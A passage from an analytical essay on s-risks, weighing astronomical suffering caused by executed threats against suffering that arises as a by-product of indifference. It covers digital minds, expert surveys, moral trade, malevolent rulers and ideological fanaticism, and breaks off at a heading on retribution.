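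*s* = 1/(1 + *k*).

| Weight of bads against goods (*k*) | Value if 1% of resources goes into executed threats | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 0.1% |

At *k* = 100, the future is only just negative if the other 99% of resources are used perfectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect that. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5–10% of the best it could be. He sets s-risks aside when stating his optimism, and calls this a big caveat. If the rest of the resources achieve only a fraction *g* of their potential, the break-even share falls to *g*/(*g* + *k*). With *g* = 10%, this share is about 9% when goods and bads weigh equally, and 0.1% when bads weigh 100 times as much.

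On the other hand, the 1% may be too high for a target with *k* = 100. Executed threats on that scale would be as bad, to the target, as losing everything it could ever have. If threateners threaten no more than they need to and targets believe them, the harm from executed threats should roughly equal the value of what the targets refused to give up. It would cancel out the whole future only if the refused demands added up to the whole future. But if targets thought each threat was only 10% likely to be carried out, threateners would have to threaten ten times as much harm, and refused demands for a tenth of everything would be enough to cancel out the future.

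Moorhouse and MacAskill's 1% example shows how sensitive the value of the future is to small shares. They don't claim that 1% is realistic, so the example can't be used as an estimate of those shares. They write that they haven't looked into threats in much depth, despite the subject's importance. In a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explained that their essay series leaves out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks such futures are very unlikely or worth ignoring.

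With the invented values in the decomposition, a future containing an executed threat has 2% of its resources spent on harm, so it is negative if *k* is above 49. Such a future has a 0.3% chance of occurring, so the expected share of resources spent on harm is 0.006%, and the expected value over all futures is negative only if *k* is above about 16,700. Someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness could therefore consider an executed threat a catastrophe and still expect the future to be good overall, counting only the harm from threats.

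### When more of a good thing stops being better

The formula assumes that value rises in proportion to resources, so that a second happy galaxy is worth as much as the first. Many people find this hard to accept and would prefer a guaranteed future of a hundred billion very happy people around one star to a tiny chance of filling the universe with happiness. They see value as bounded above, so additional goods matter less and less as the total approaches a ceiling.

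Such people don't need the whole universe to be good, but whether they should worry about threats that use up 1% of resources depends on how their view combines goods and bads. *No Easy Eutopia* and its summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, distinguish two methods, where *g* is the amount of good and *b* the amount of bad. The first subtracts bads from goods and then applies the ceiling, which gives *f*(*g* − *b*). The second values goods and bads separately and adds the results, which gives *f*(*g*) + *h*(*b*).

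The difference is enormous at cosmic scale. Suppose civilisation spreads to 10²² star systems, and one star system full of goods has half the maximum possible value, as with the function *f*(*x*) = *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of star systems. If one star system contains bads instead of goods, subtracting the bads from the goods before applying *f* hardly changes the total. Valuing them separately gives almost 1 for the goods and −0.5 for the bads, so the one bad star system halves the value of the future.

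The next table shows how much the future is worth if executed threats take up 1% of the resources, on a scale where the best possible future is worth 1. In the last two rows, the weight on bads multiplies their disvalue after the function is applied.

| How the view values the future | Bads weigh the same as goods | Bads weigh 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling, in proportion to resources | 0.98 | −0.01 |
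| Ceiling and floor, bads subtracted first | almost 1 | almost −1 |
| Ceiling and floor, valued separately | almost 0 | almost −99 |
| Ceiling but no floor, valued separately | about −10²⁰ | about −10²² |

Moorhouse and MacAskill go through the same cases without numbers, considering whether society would reach a "mostly great" future, one with more than half of the best achievable value, if executed threats took up a small but meaningful share of resources. They think this is likely only if value has an upper limit, bads are subtracted from goods before that limit is applied, and bads don't weigh very heavily. If goods and bads are valued separately, the future's value is zero or negative when the lower limit is at least as far from zero as the upper limit, and probably negative when there is no lower limit.

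They are uncertain whether a mostly great future is likely on views that set no upper limit on value and give bads little extra weight. This is mainly because such a future would need nearly all resources to go to one very particular use, which other groups probably won't want, and not because of threats. If a view with no upper limit also gives bads heavy weight, a mostly great future becomes unlikely because executed threats subtract from the value of the goods.

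Subtracting first is the only view that tolerates 1%, but its result depends heavily on the exact share. With *k* = 100, threats that used 0.98% of resources would leave the future almost perfect, while threats that used 1% would make it almost as bad as possible. *No Easy Eutopia* calls this problem scale tipping and counts it against the view. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that there is any floor on how bad a future can be. If there were one, and goods and bads were valued separately, any amount of extra torment in an already terrible world would be acceptable in exchange for a little more happiness. They conclude that separate valuation without a floor is perhaps the least implausible bounded view. It is also the view on which executed threats reduce the future's value most.

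A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that separate valuation is implausible because it is unclear whether one should add up the goods and bads of moments, lives or galaxies. He proposed multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off, which avoids scale tipping. If minds are spread evenly over the resources, this view gives 0.98 of the maximum in the 1% example with equal weights, the same as a view with no ceiling. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the basic idea, and agreed that it avoids scale tipping, but thought it would probably make humanity's early extinction look very good in expectation.

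A ceiling also matters only if it applies to what our own civilisation adds. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, most of which is beyond our reach, then everything humanity does makes only a small difference to the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small change, so the proportional formula still applies.

So people can't dismiss executed threats just because they don't want to maximise happiness across the universe. Moorhouse made the general point in a comment on his and MacAskill's summary that reasonable views on which extra goods matter less and less will tend to be more sensitive to bads, and that having more actors may increase the expected amount of bads as well as goods.

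### What the weight on bads contains

The *k* in these examples combines a moral weight and a physical ratio, and people can disagree about each separately. The moral weight is how much a unit of suffering matters compared with a unit of happiness. The physical ratio is how much suffering a unit of resources can produce compared with how much happiness. A *k* of 100 might mean that suffering matters 100 times as much and takes the same resources to produce, that the two matter equally but the same resources can produce 100 times as much suffering, or that each factor is 10. Better knowledge of how minds work could change estimates of the physical ratio, but the moral weight would still depend on one's values.

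The philosopher Knutsson (2017), who replied to Shulman, noticed this difficulty. If two utilitarians disagree about how much hedonium would make up for some dolorium, we can't tell from their answers whether they disagree about ethics or about future technology.

The intensity ratio S differs from both of these because it compares deliberate suffering with by-product suffering and doesn't involve happiness. Someone who decides that suffering matters 100 times more than they had thought should therefore multiply the importance of both threats and by-products by 100. In the invented example at the start, the weight given to expected suffering would rise from 0.6 to 60 units for threats and from 0.3 to 30 for by-products. A suffering-focused view can thus be a reason to care much more about s-risks in general without being a reason to rank threats above other sources.

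Giving extra weight to intense suffering does change the ranking. In the engineering example, S was 1,000 because Red's threat involved 100 times as many suffering minds and each suffered ten times as badly. If suffering that is ten times as intense counts as 100 times as bad, the ratio rises to 10,000. If no amount of mild suffering can add up to extreme suffering, a by-product that consists only of mild suffering no longer affects the comparison.

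A threatener (Red) would base the threat on what the target (Blue) most wants to prevent. Knutsson points out that hardware designed to maximize total pain might not produce intense pain, since a vast number of mild pains could add up to more. Red would threaten the largest total if that is what Blue cares about, but would threaten extreme suffering, possibly in fewer minds, if Blue cares most about the worst-off. The same resources could therefore cause very different kinds of suffering, depending on the values of the target who refused.

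Some people also think that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* notes that even those who think it good to create happy lives can leave open whether such lives outweigh extremely bad ones. If happy lives can't outweigh them, *k* has no upper limit and the break-even share is zero. On this view, a single executed threat that caused extreme suffering would outweigh everything good in the future, but so would a single instance of equally extreme suffering that arose as a by-product.

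### Whether suffering is cheaper to produce than happiness

In everyday life, extreme suffering seems much easier to bring about than extreme happiness. Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* observes that most people wouldn't accept torture in return for any emotional experience of the same length. If the same were true of artificial minds, the physical ratio would be well above 1, and a small share of resources could do more harm than the rest could make up for.

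Shulman argues that human experience is a poor guide here. Pain and pleasure evolved to guide animals' behavior, and a fatal injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it, so we should expect the worst pains to be stronger than the best pleasures. Someone designing hedonium or dolorium wouldn't need it to guide behavior in this way, and both would presumably need similar connections to memory, decision-making and conscious reflection. He therefore expects, by default, that a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as suffering.

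The commenter Gwern objected that this symmetry would be surprising, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. If pleasure corresponds to order and pain to disorder, pleasure should take more energy to create and maintain. Someone replied that evolution linked pain to bodily damage because this was useful, and that artificial minds need not work the same way. Gwern then restated the argument for minds that have goals for the outside world and accurate information about it, which could be satisfied only by arranging the world to suit them.

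The reply seems convincing for pure pleasure, but Gwern's second version matters if the target's idea of a good future includes more than pleasure. Many people also want freedom, variety, friendship and contact with reality, and they may consider a future much less good if it lacks any of these. A terrible future can be repetitive, lonely and illusory without being any less terrible. For these people, suffering may well take fewer resources to produce than a comparably good future, even if Shulman is right about hedonium and dolorium.

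Knutsson doubts that Shulman's claim is clear enough to assess. He compares it to the question of whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which has no answer until somebody explains what a unit of each would be. One proposed unit is the smallest difference a subject can notice. But hardware built to produce as many of these as possible might seem to exploit this definition, because it could register a huge number of them without seeming to suffer severely. Knutsson adds that Shulman compares only the energy needed to run the hardware. Hardware for pain might still be easier to invent or build than hardware for pleasure, which would matter to a threatener that had to act soon.

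Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics*, objects that Shulman assumes symmetry without defending it. On a view that goes back to Epicurus, the best possible experience is the absence of any disturbance, so there may be no pleasures as extreme as the worst pains. Vinding also argues that equal intensity wouldn't imply equal moral importance. Shulman allowed for this by treating the trade-off between pain and pleasure as a separate, moral question, but he suspected that people who had experienced both extreme pleasure and extreme pain would give less priority to pain. Vinding replies that most people haven't experienced the worst suffering either, so our limited experience might just as well lead us to underrate it.

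Neither side has measurements, and nobody knows how to build either kind of hardware. It seems reasonable to give some weight to a physical ratio of 1 and some to much higher ratios, but if we average them, a very high average *k* may reflect little more than the choice of units. *No Easy Eutopia* describes a similar problem with uncertainty about moral views. In its example, the worst feasible future is as bad as the best is good on two views, and 10,000 times as bad on a third. If we have equal confidence in all three and set the value of the best future at 1 on each, the worst is on average 3,334 times as bad as the best is good. If we instead set the worst at −1, it is only 1.5 times as bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject both ways of setting the scale and draw no strong conclusion about which alternative to use.

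Even if Shulman's symmetry is correct, it would not settle how threats compare with by-products, because S depends on how badly minds suffer when nobody intends them to. Vinding suggests that intense suffering helped animals survive and might help artificial minds too, if the future is highly competitive. Beings designed to be as motivated as possible might even suffer as intensely as possible. If so, the simulated minds in the engineering example would suffer as badly as those in Red's threat, and S would fall from 1,000 to 100.

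## Suffering as a by-product of indifference and computation

The chance of astronomical suffering as a by-product depends on what powerful agents are trying to do, because some activities might require minds that suffer, while others could easily be done without them.

### Where the suffering could come from

A civilisation spread over many star systems would need enormous amounts of mental work, and digital workers might do most of it. DiGiovanni compares their possible treatment to slavery. Slaveholders generally allowed suffering because they gave their victims so little moral consideration, not because they aimed to cause it, except as punishment. Digital labour could cause astronomical suffering if the workers can suffer, if designing workers that don't is difficult or expensive, and if whoever is in charge keeps using them for a very long time.

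According to Baumann, such workers might suffer if they learn from penalties. Animals evolved to learn from pain, which suggests that learning may be more efficient with penalties as well as rewards, and a sufficiently complex system might experience those penalties as suffering. Forethought points out that designers could create digital minds that never complain, which would remove the most obvious sign that something was wrong.

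Suffering could also occur inside systems that nobody thinks of as workers. A large planning system might contain many small components that each pursue a goal and register failure, and some of them might suffer even if the system as a whole doesn't. Brian Tomasik, one of the first people to write about s-risks, called such components "suffering subroutines". Any advanced civilisation would probably run astronomical numbers of them, so this route depends almost entirely on whether such simple things can suffer, and how much. With a million subroutines for every humanlike mind, the subroutines would account for most of the suffering if each suffered more than a millionth as much as the average humanlike mind, but nobody knows how to check whether they would.

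Some digital minds may be something between a worker and a subroutine. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a forecast for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests that plentiful computing power could lead to large numbers of minds that each contribute only a little to a large project. When each mind matters so little to the result, its owner has little reason to check on its welfare.

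Detailed simulations are a third possible source. An AI system might simulate people to learn about human psychology, or its opponents to predict what they will do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside an AI system's own computations. DiGiovanni gives the example of a civilisation that simulates how other intelligent species might evolve, so that it can avoid harmful encounters with them. Each run contains many generations of animals that starve and eat one another, and intervening to help them would make the results less accurate.

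Simulations would cause astronomical suffering only if detailed models were much more useful than rough ones, the detailed models contained beings that can suffer, and demand for new simulations continued. An AI system might learn most of what it needs to know about human psychology from its first few thousand runs and then store the results. But predicting particular opponents in changing circumstances could require new runs indefinitely. Some of this demand might come from attempts to avoid conflict, since Clifton thought that finding out how willing a large civilisation is to fight might require simulations that use a lot of computing power. Better bargaining could therefore reduce executed threats but increase by-product suffering.

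Entertainment seems less likely to reach this scale. People have enjoyed gladiator fights and public executions, and many now enjoy violent games and films. As Baumann notes, fictional violence has no victims, but it might if the characters became sentient. The number of characters would probably depend on the number of spectators, though, so suffering on this scale would require a vast audience or a vast cast for each spectator. Characters that only acted as if they were in pain would also satisfy most audiences. If an audience insisted on real pain, the suffering would be better classified as cruelty.

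Finally, a civilisation might spread wildlife to other planets, either by making them habitable or by sending microbes and letting them evolve. If nobody protected the resulting animals, each living planet would on average contain as much suffering as Earth's evolutionary history. A civilisation that reached 10²² star systems would create 10¹⁶ living planets even if the project had little support and seeded only one planet per million systems.

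DiGiovanni thinks the incentives to create biological life may be fairly weak in the long run, partly because digital minds would be more efficient. But people who value untouched nature for its own sake wouldn't accept a digital substitute, and wouldn't want anyone to interfere with the animals. An AI system that faithfully served human values might therefore be more likely to spread wildlife than one whose goals had nothing to do with life. Wildlife would still use only a tiny share of resources. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and a civilisation could use most of the rest for computing. If even a small part of that computing involved suffering, that suffering could easily outweigh that of wild animals.

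### Whether digital systems can suffer

All of these routes except wildlife require that digital systems can suffer, which is unsettled. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, describe two opposing positions. The first is that what a thing is made of doesn't matter, so silicon could support consciousness as well as neurons do. The second is that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness requires particular biological structures or a metabolism. If the second position is right, no computer program will ever suffer, however closely its behaviour resembles ours. Fernandez and colleagues don't rule out AI suffering, and they stress that nobody has a reliable test for it.

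If digital minds can't suffer, executed threats would also cause less suffering. If Red carried out its threat against Blue by tormenting a billion simulated minds, none of them would feel anything. Red could still threaten to harm biological beings, but it would need far more resources for each victim. General scepticism about digital suffering is therefore a reason to worry less about s-risks as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about which source is the largest.

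The comparison between threats and by-products depends partly on which kinds of computation can suffer. If only detailed simulations of brains can suffer, most digital workers and nearly all subroutines would not, because their designers would have no reason to copy a brain. A threatener could still choose to simulate brains because they suffer. If very simple processes can also suffer, by-product suffering would increase more than suffering from threats, because a civilisation would run such processes everywhere without noticing.

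People may also be wrong about whether AI systems are conscious. Fernandez and colleagues compare four futures, according to whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. In their ranking, the worst future is the one in which AI systems are conscious but society denies it, because suffering could then occur on an enormous scale without anyone objecting. The second worst is the one in which society wrongly believes that AI systems are conscious. The assessment is qualitative and also covers dangers other than AI suffering, such as humans losing power.

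These mistakes have opposite effects on the comparison with threats. A society that wrongly denies digital suffering will do little to prevent it as a by-product, but nobody can extort much from that society by threatening to torment digital minds. If a society instead wrongly believes that digital minds can suffer, it may receive such threats and refuse them, but carrying them out won't hurt anyone.

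### What experts forecast

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Caviola and Saad asked them to consider only systems with roughly human or greater capacity for welfare, so the results don't cover suffering subroutines.

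The median participant gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle. The median probability that they would be created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Participants thought simulated brains were the most likely type to be capable of experience, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning. If such a system arrived by 2040, the median estimates suggested that digital minds would collectively have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

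Capacity for welfare includes the capacity for happiness, so these numbers don't predict suffering. Participants disagreed about whether digital minds would have good lives on balance, but leaned slightly towards yes. Optimists said that people might design digital minds for wellbeing and that the minds might be able to modify themselves. Pessimists expected designers to neglect welfare and owners to mistreat the minds, and some worried about intense suffering during training. Participants also disagreed about whether people would create digital minds on purpose or as an accidental result of other work, which matters because minds created by accident are unlikely to have been designed for happiness.

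Net welfare can also be positive even when there is a lot of suffering. If 90 out of 100 digital minds each have a life worth 2 and the other ten each have a life worth −10, the total is +80, although one mind in ten is suffering severely. A survey respondent who expected this would correctly answer that welfare would be net positive, so the respondents' mild optimism is weak evidence that by-product suffering will be small.

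Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. This may not have affected the timing estimates much, at least. They report that a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found that AI researchers and the American public also gave 2050 as the median date by which AI systems with subjective experience would be 50% likely to exist.

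Shiller estimated numbers without trying to decide which systems are conscious. He counted AI systems as digital minds if they had enough of the traits that make people take them seriously as individuals:

- stable goals
- a coherent personality
- the ability to act in a complex environment
- the ability to learn and change
- general intelligence

He based one estimate on the possible uses of such systems and how quickly people might adopt them, and another on trends in AI chips. Together they suggest there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but the 95% confidence interval spans several orders of magnitude.

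In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are companions, personal assistants and video-game characters, whose numbers depend on how many humans want them. But the average over all his scenarios depends mostly on unlikely ones with huge numbers of minds, mainly participants in simulations and replacements for office workers. Chatbots and virtual friends may therefore be the wrong systems to use when estimating expected by-product suffering.

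Even so, these forecasts fall well short of an s-risk. Shiller's estimates range from millions to tens of billions of minds, and people already kill tens of billions of farmed animals every year. If each digital mind suffered as much as a farmed animal, the total might resemble factory farming, but Baumann's definition requires several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. To reach that scale, by-product suffering would have to keep growing long after 2050, probably through space settlement. The forecasts mainly show that a large population of digital minds could exist early enough for its treatment to become established before space settlement.

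A later survey asked about AI welfare but obtained little usable information. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds on 24 risks from AI. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. One of the risks was AI welfare and rights, in which 48 of the experts claimed expertise.

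The scale described ten areas of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none covered harm to AI systems. Experts were told to use the entry for human and civil rights and adjust it for AI systems. Many found this difficult, and some rated the harm that humans might suffer from confusion about AI consciousness. Saeri and colleagues therefore left AI welfare out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings don't mean experts consider it unimportant.

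They also report that experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. AI welfare is one of the 24, but this doesn't imply a 5% chance of mass suffering among AI systems, because a catastrophe on this scale means something like a million human deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The written comments are more informative than the ratings. One expert was more than 99.999% sure that the risk amounts to nothing, but added that in the remaining 0.0001% of cases, developers might immediately cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming in history. If that means a million times more, a one-in-a-million chance of it equals all factory farming so far in expected suffering. Another expert listed the neglect of AI welfare among the three AI risks that worried them most. These two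 experts might disagree only about whether AI systems can suffer, and agree on how much suffering there would be if they could.

### Why by-products may be the most probable source

By-product suffering can occur without an adversary, even in peacetime. In the invented figures at the start, it was a hundred times more likely than an executed threat. The exact ratio means nothing, but by-product suffering does seem more likely.

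Indifference also arises much more easily than cruelty or a credible commitment to cause harm. DiGiovanni argues that most goals an agent could have take no account of suffering. An AI system with such a goal wouldn't try to create suffering, but it would run a useful computation even if doing so caused suffering. People can be similarly indifferent to beings they don't identify with, and the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected the public to greatly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare.

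Suffering might arise as a by-product even if nearly everyone cared about it. Forethought describes futures shaped by evolutionary pressure rather than by anyone's choice. If companies or colonies that protect their digital workers grow slightly more slowly than those that don't, the less protective ones could end up with most of the resources, even if a majority objected at the start.

Factory farming is the best precedent for suffering caused by indifference. According to Forethought, it didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. DiGiovanni estimates that at least 10 billion land animals have been killed for meat every year since 1970, and the number may have grown sevenfold while the human population little more than doubled. Hardly anyone involved wanted the animals to suffer. The suffering increased because people wanted cheap meat and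 new methods let farmers cut costs by keeping animals in worse conditions.

It also increased during a century in which many societies made moral progress on civil rights and the treatment of women. Forethought suggests that this is because groups that faced discrimination could protest, strike and persuade, whereas chickens can't. Digital minds might be able to, and most of the experts in Caviola and Saad's survey expected a sizable number of them to claim consistently that they have experiences or deserve legal protection. But a company that found such claims inconvenient could train its systems to deny having experiences, whether or not they had them.

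The precedent is limited, however, because farmers started with animals that could already suffer, and nobody knows how to breed a chicken that feels nothing. Designers of digital workers start from scratch and could leave suffering out if they knew what produced it. Factory farming may also be temporary, since cultivated meat could eliminate the demand for animal products, as DiGiovanni mentions. If suffering is typical only of an early, clumsy stage of each technology, factory farming is weak evidence about a civilisation that lasts for billions of years. It is better evidence that people will tolerate enormous suffering as a by-product than that useful work will always require it.

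### Why the total may be small

Baumann argues that penalties help learning, but this doesn't show that a system has to experience them as pain. In reinforcement learning, the training method he has in mind, a program receives numerical rewards and learns to maximize their total. An engineer could add 10 to every reward so that none was negative, and in a task of fixed length the best strategy would be the same. The program might learn faster or more slowly, but a minus sign alone can't be what makes it suffer. Whatever does cause suffering may be unnecessary for good performance.

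Suffering that isn't needed may waste computing power. If it does, a designer who only wanted cheap results would remove it. Even Red, which doesn't care about suffering, would then run simulations without it.

An indifferent agent such as Red will remove suffering if doing so saves money. If removal would raise its computing costs by even a thousandth of one per cent, Red will refuse, because it places no value on the benefit. A low cost makes removal more likely only if the agent cares at least slightly about the suffering, or if somebody else is willing to pay. Simulations may be the hardest case, because the suffering could be part of what the simulation is meant to reproduce.

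By-product suffering should also be milder than deliberate torment per unit of resources, which the intensity ratio reflects. The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad mostly doubted that digital minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would contribute much to total welfare in the first ten years. This is little evidence about later minds, but it is some reason not to assume that ordinary digital workers would suffer in ways far beyond human experience.

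So a sceptic can accept that indifferent agents will probably hold a lot of power and still expect little suffering from them. To estimate the risk, we have to multiply the probability that an agent is indifferent by the probability that its best methods involve suffering. The first probability may be high, but there is hardly any evidence about the second.

### Whether those who care could pay the others

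Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay on moral trade describes another way by-product suffering could shrink. They imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money than their coins. Similarly, a minority that cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds better. Superintelligent AI systems might find such deals, negotiate them at little expense and write contracts that nobody could break.

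How much the minority could achieve depends on how many resources it takes to remove the suffering. Suppose 10% of all resources go into activities that involve suffering, and removing the suffering would take an extra 5% of those resources. The minority would then need 0.5% of all resources to remove all of it. If it controls 1%, it can do this and keep half its resources. Forethought also considers minorities as small as one person in a million. If such a group had only a millionth of all resources and spent everything on this, again at an extra 5%, it would remove the suffering from 0.02% of the activities. It could remove all the suffering only if that took no more than an extra 0.001%.

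The minority may also prefer to spend its resources on something else. In the earlier engineering example, each unit of computing caused a thousandth of the worst suffering it could have produced. A group might value happiness without limit and consider the worst use of a unit of resources exactly as bad as the best use is good. For this group, cleaning up one unit of Red's computing would do as much good as the best use of 0.001 units of resources, but would take 0.05 units. Creating happy minds with those 0.05 units would do 50 times as much good, so the group wouldn't give Red resources for the cleanup unless it took less than 0.1% of a unit.

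A group that considers the worst use of resources 100 times as bad as the best use is good would value the same clean-up at 0.1, twice its cost, and would pay for it. People are therefore likely to pay to remove by-product suffering if it is intense, very cheap to remove, or of special concern to those with money. Mild suffering that is moderately expensive to remove could persist on an enormous scale, even if many people would prefer a universe without it.

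Forethought is pessimistic about trade between groups that each want as many resources as possible for one very particular purpose, because no compromise will give either group much more than it could achieve alone. This objection is less serious here, because Red can keep doing everything it wants with its computers and only has to accept compensation for doing it in a way that uses slightly more resources.

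Hidden information could be a bigger problem. Only Red knows how much it would cost to remove the suffering, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If the minority offers 0.06 for each unit and Red holds out for 0.09, they may fail to agree even though the true cost is 0.05, and the suffering would then continue. The minority also has to know which computations contain suffering. Otherwise, it may overlook subroutines that suffer and pay to change systems that only seem to.

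Moral trade fails completely if nobody who cares has anything to trade. Forethought lists concentration of power as a major obstacle, because a small ruling group is less likely to include people with the right values. If a single indifferent AI system controlled everything, no minority could make it an offer. By-product suffering is therefore hardest to prevent in the kind of future where executed threats are least likely. Majority rule can cause a similar failure if a vote decides how everyone may treat digital minds and the minority can't trade for exemptions, however much it would offer.

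Payments could also encourage people to create suffering. If Blue pays Red 0.07 for every unit of computing that Red cleans up at a cost of 0.05, Red makes a profit of 0.02. A third power that has no use for simulations may then start some so that Blue will pay it to stop. It would create suffering minds only to get paid, so by Elhauge's test this would be extortion. If Blue refused, the suffering that followed would be threat-driven. Blue could announce that it won't pay for activities that began after a certain date, but this would also exclude the many genuine activities that a growing civilisation keeps starting.

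Blue might do better to fund research into methods that don't involve suffering, then give the results away. Forethought mentions a similar deal in which someone pays a shop to discount alternatives to animal products. A single discovery could be copied across any number of star systems, and if the new method needed no more resources than the old one, even an indifferent power would have no reason to reject it. Such research wouldn't help with simulations that are useful because they reproduce minds that suffer.

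## Suffering caused by cruelty, retribution and errors in an AI's goals

A way to run simulations with less suffering would satisfy an indifferent power such as Red, but not a ruler who wanted the simulated minds to suffer or an AI system whose goals included causing suffering. Such agents should be much rarer than indifferent ones, but they might devote everything they control to causing suffering.

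### Malevolent rulers

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe malevolence using four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others, with no concern for morality
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt
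- sadism: pleasure in other people's pain

Of the four traits, only sadism involves valuing suffering for its own sake, but the traits tend to occur together. Some psychologists have proposed a common "Dark Factor" behind them, much like the general factor behind performance on different intelligence tests. A ruler who gained power through deceit and ruthlessness is therefore more likely than most people to be a sadist. The traits also seem fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic.

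Everyone has malevolent traits to some degree, so how common malevolence is depends on where one draws the line. Many people enjoy a political opponent's minor embarrassment, but few would enjoy watching someone being tortured. Althaus and Baumann think people with strong dark traits may be more common among business, military and political leaders than in the general population. Narcissists and Machiavellians often crave power, and their traits may help them get it, especially where rivals settle disputes by betrayal and murder. If 1% of people were extremely malevolent, and each was ten times as likely as other people to become a supreme ruler, about 9% of supreme rulers would be extremely malevolent.

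Hitler, Stalin and Mao are the standard examples. After the attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had his men film the slow hanging of the plotters, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that he loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for such traits in leaders who did great harm, and that power corrupts people. They also point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. This suggests that personality matters, although both men inherited a more settled state than Stalin did.

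Death and dependence on other people limited the cruelty of past dictators. Advanced AI could remove both limits. A ruler with obedient AI systems would no longer need loyal soldiers or police officers, and might live indefinitely by having his mind copied onto a computer. If he controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain him. AI alignment, in the narrow sense of making a system do what its user wants, would only make such a ruler more effective.

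Even so, *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a 2024 essay, considers it very unlikely by default that any agent would create astronomical suffering out of sadism. One reason is that a ruler who enjoys watching his enemies suffer can watch only a limited number of them. To cause suffering on an astronomical scale, he would have to care about the number of victims, including those he will never see.

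### Ideological fanaticism

Althaus and several co-authors later examined belief instead of personality in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They define fanatics by their absolute certainty, their division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and their willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. Fanatics needn't have malevolent personalities. Many believe they are doing good and, unlike a selfish psychopath, would die for their cause.

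Althaus and his co-authors consider fanaticism a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Holocaust, Stalin's purges and the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China. They attribute 174 million deaths in that period to fanatical actors, or 69% of all deaths in episodes of mass violence that killed more than half a million people.

This is good evidence that fanatics commit a large share of deliberate atrocities. It can't show that deliberate harm exceeds incidental harm, because the count leaves out unintended deaths, such as the 25 to 30 million from famine in British India and about 30 million in China's Great Leap Forward. Adding just these two lowers deliberate killing by fanatics from 69% to about 56% of the total. The count also leaves out factory farming, as the paper acknowledges.

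The Great Leap Forward also shows how much classification matters. In 2020, Althaus and Baumann listed it among atrocities in which malevolent dictators were directly involved. The later paper excludes it because Mao's agricultural policies seem to have caused the famine unintentionally.

Althaus and his co-authors defend the focus on intentions by arguing that technology gives powerful agents more control over events. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen dramatically since 1800, and a technologically mature civilisation might suffer only the harms that somebody wanted. The argument is convincing for accidents and natural disasters, but much less so for harm caused by indifference, as the growth of factory farming shows.

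In an online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist objected that confident, seemingly rational worldviews can be dangerous too, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged while presenting liberal democracy as a universal ideal. A co-author of the paper agreed that the United States bore substantial responsibility, but blamed fanatical anti-communism. Another reader wondered whether this excused liberalism from its own failures. The exchange doesn't undermine the larger cases, but if any massacre with an ideological motive counts as fanatical, the 69% partly reflects the paper's choice of definition.

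They estimate very roughly that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views today. But the three states they consider clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan) have only about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics also tend to reject inconvenient evidence and quarrel with potential allies. However, they are more willing than most people to seize power by force.

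The authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to take over the world, but they also describe a third possibility, in which fanatics permanently control a small part of the universe. North Korea has survived with an economy of about $30 billion partly because attacking it would be dangerous. If defence remains easier than conquest in space, other powers might similarly leave a fanatical regime alone. A regime that controlled even 1% of the accessible universe could cause astronomical suffering.

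### Retribution

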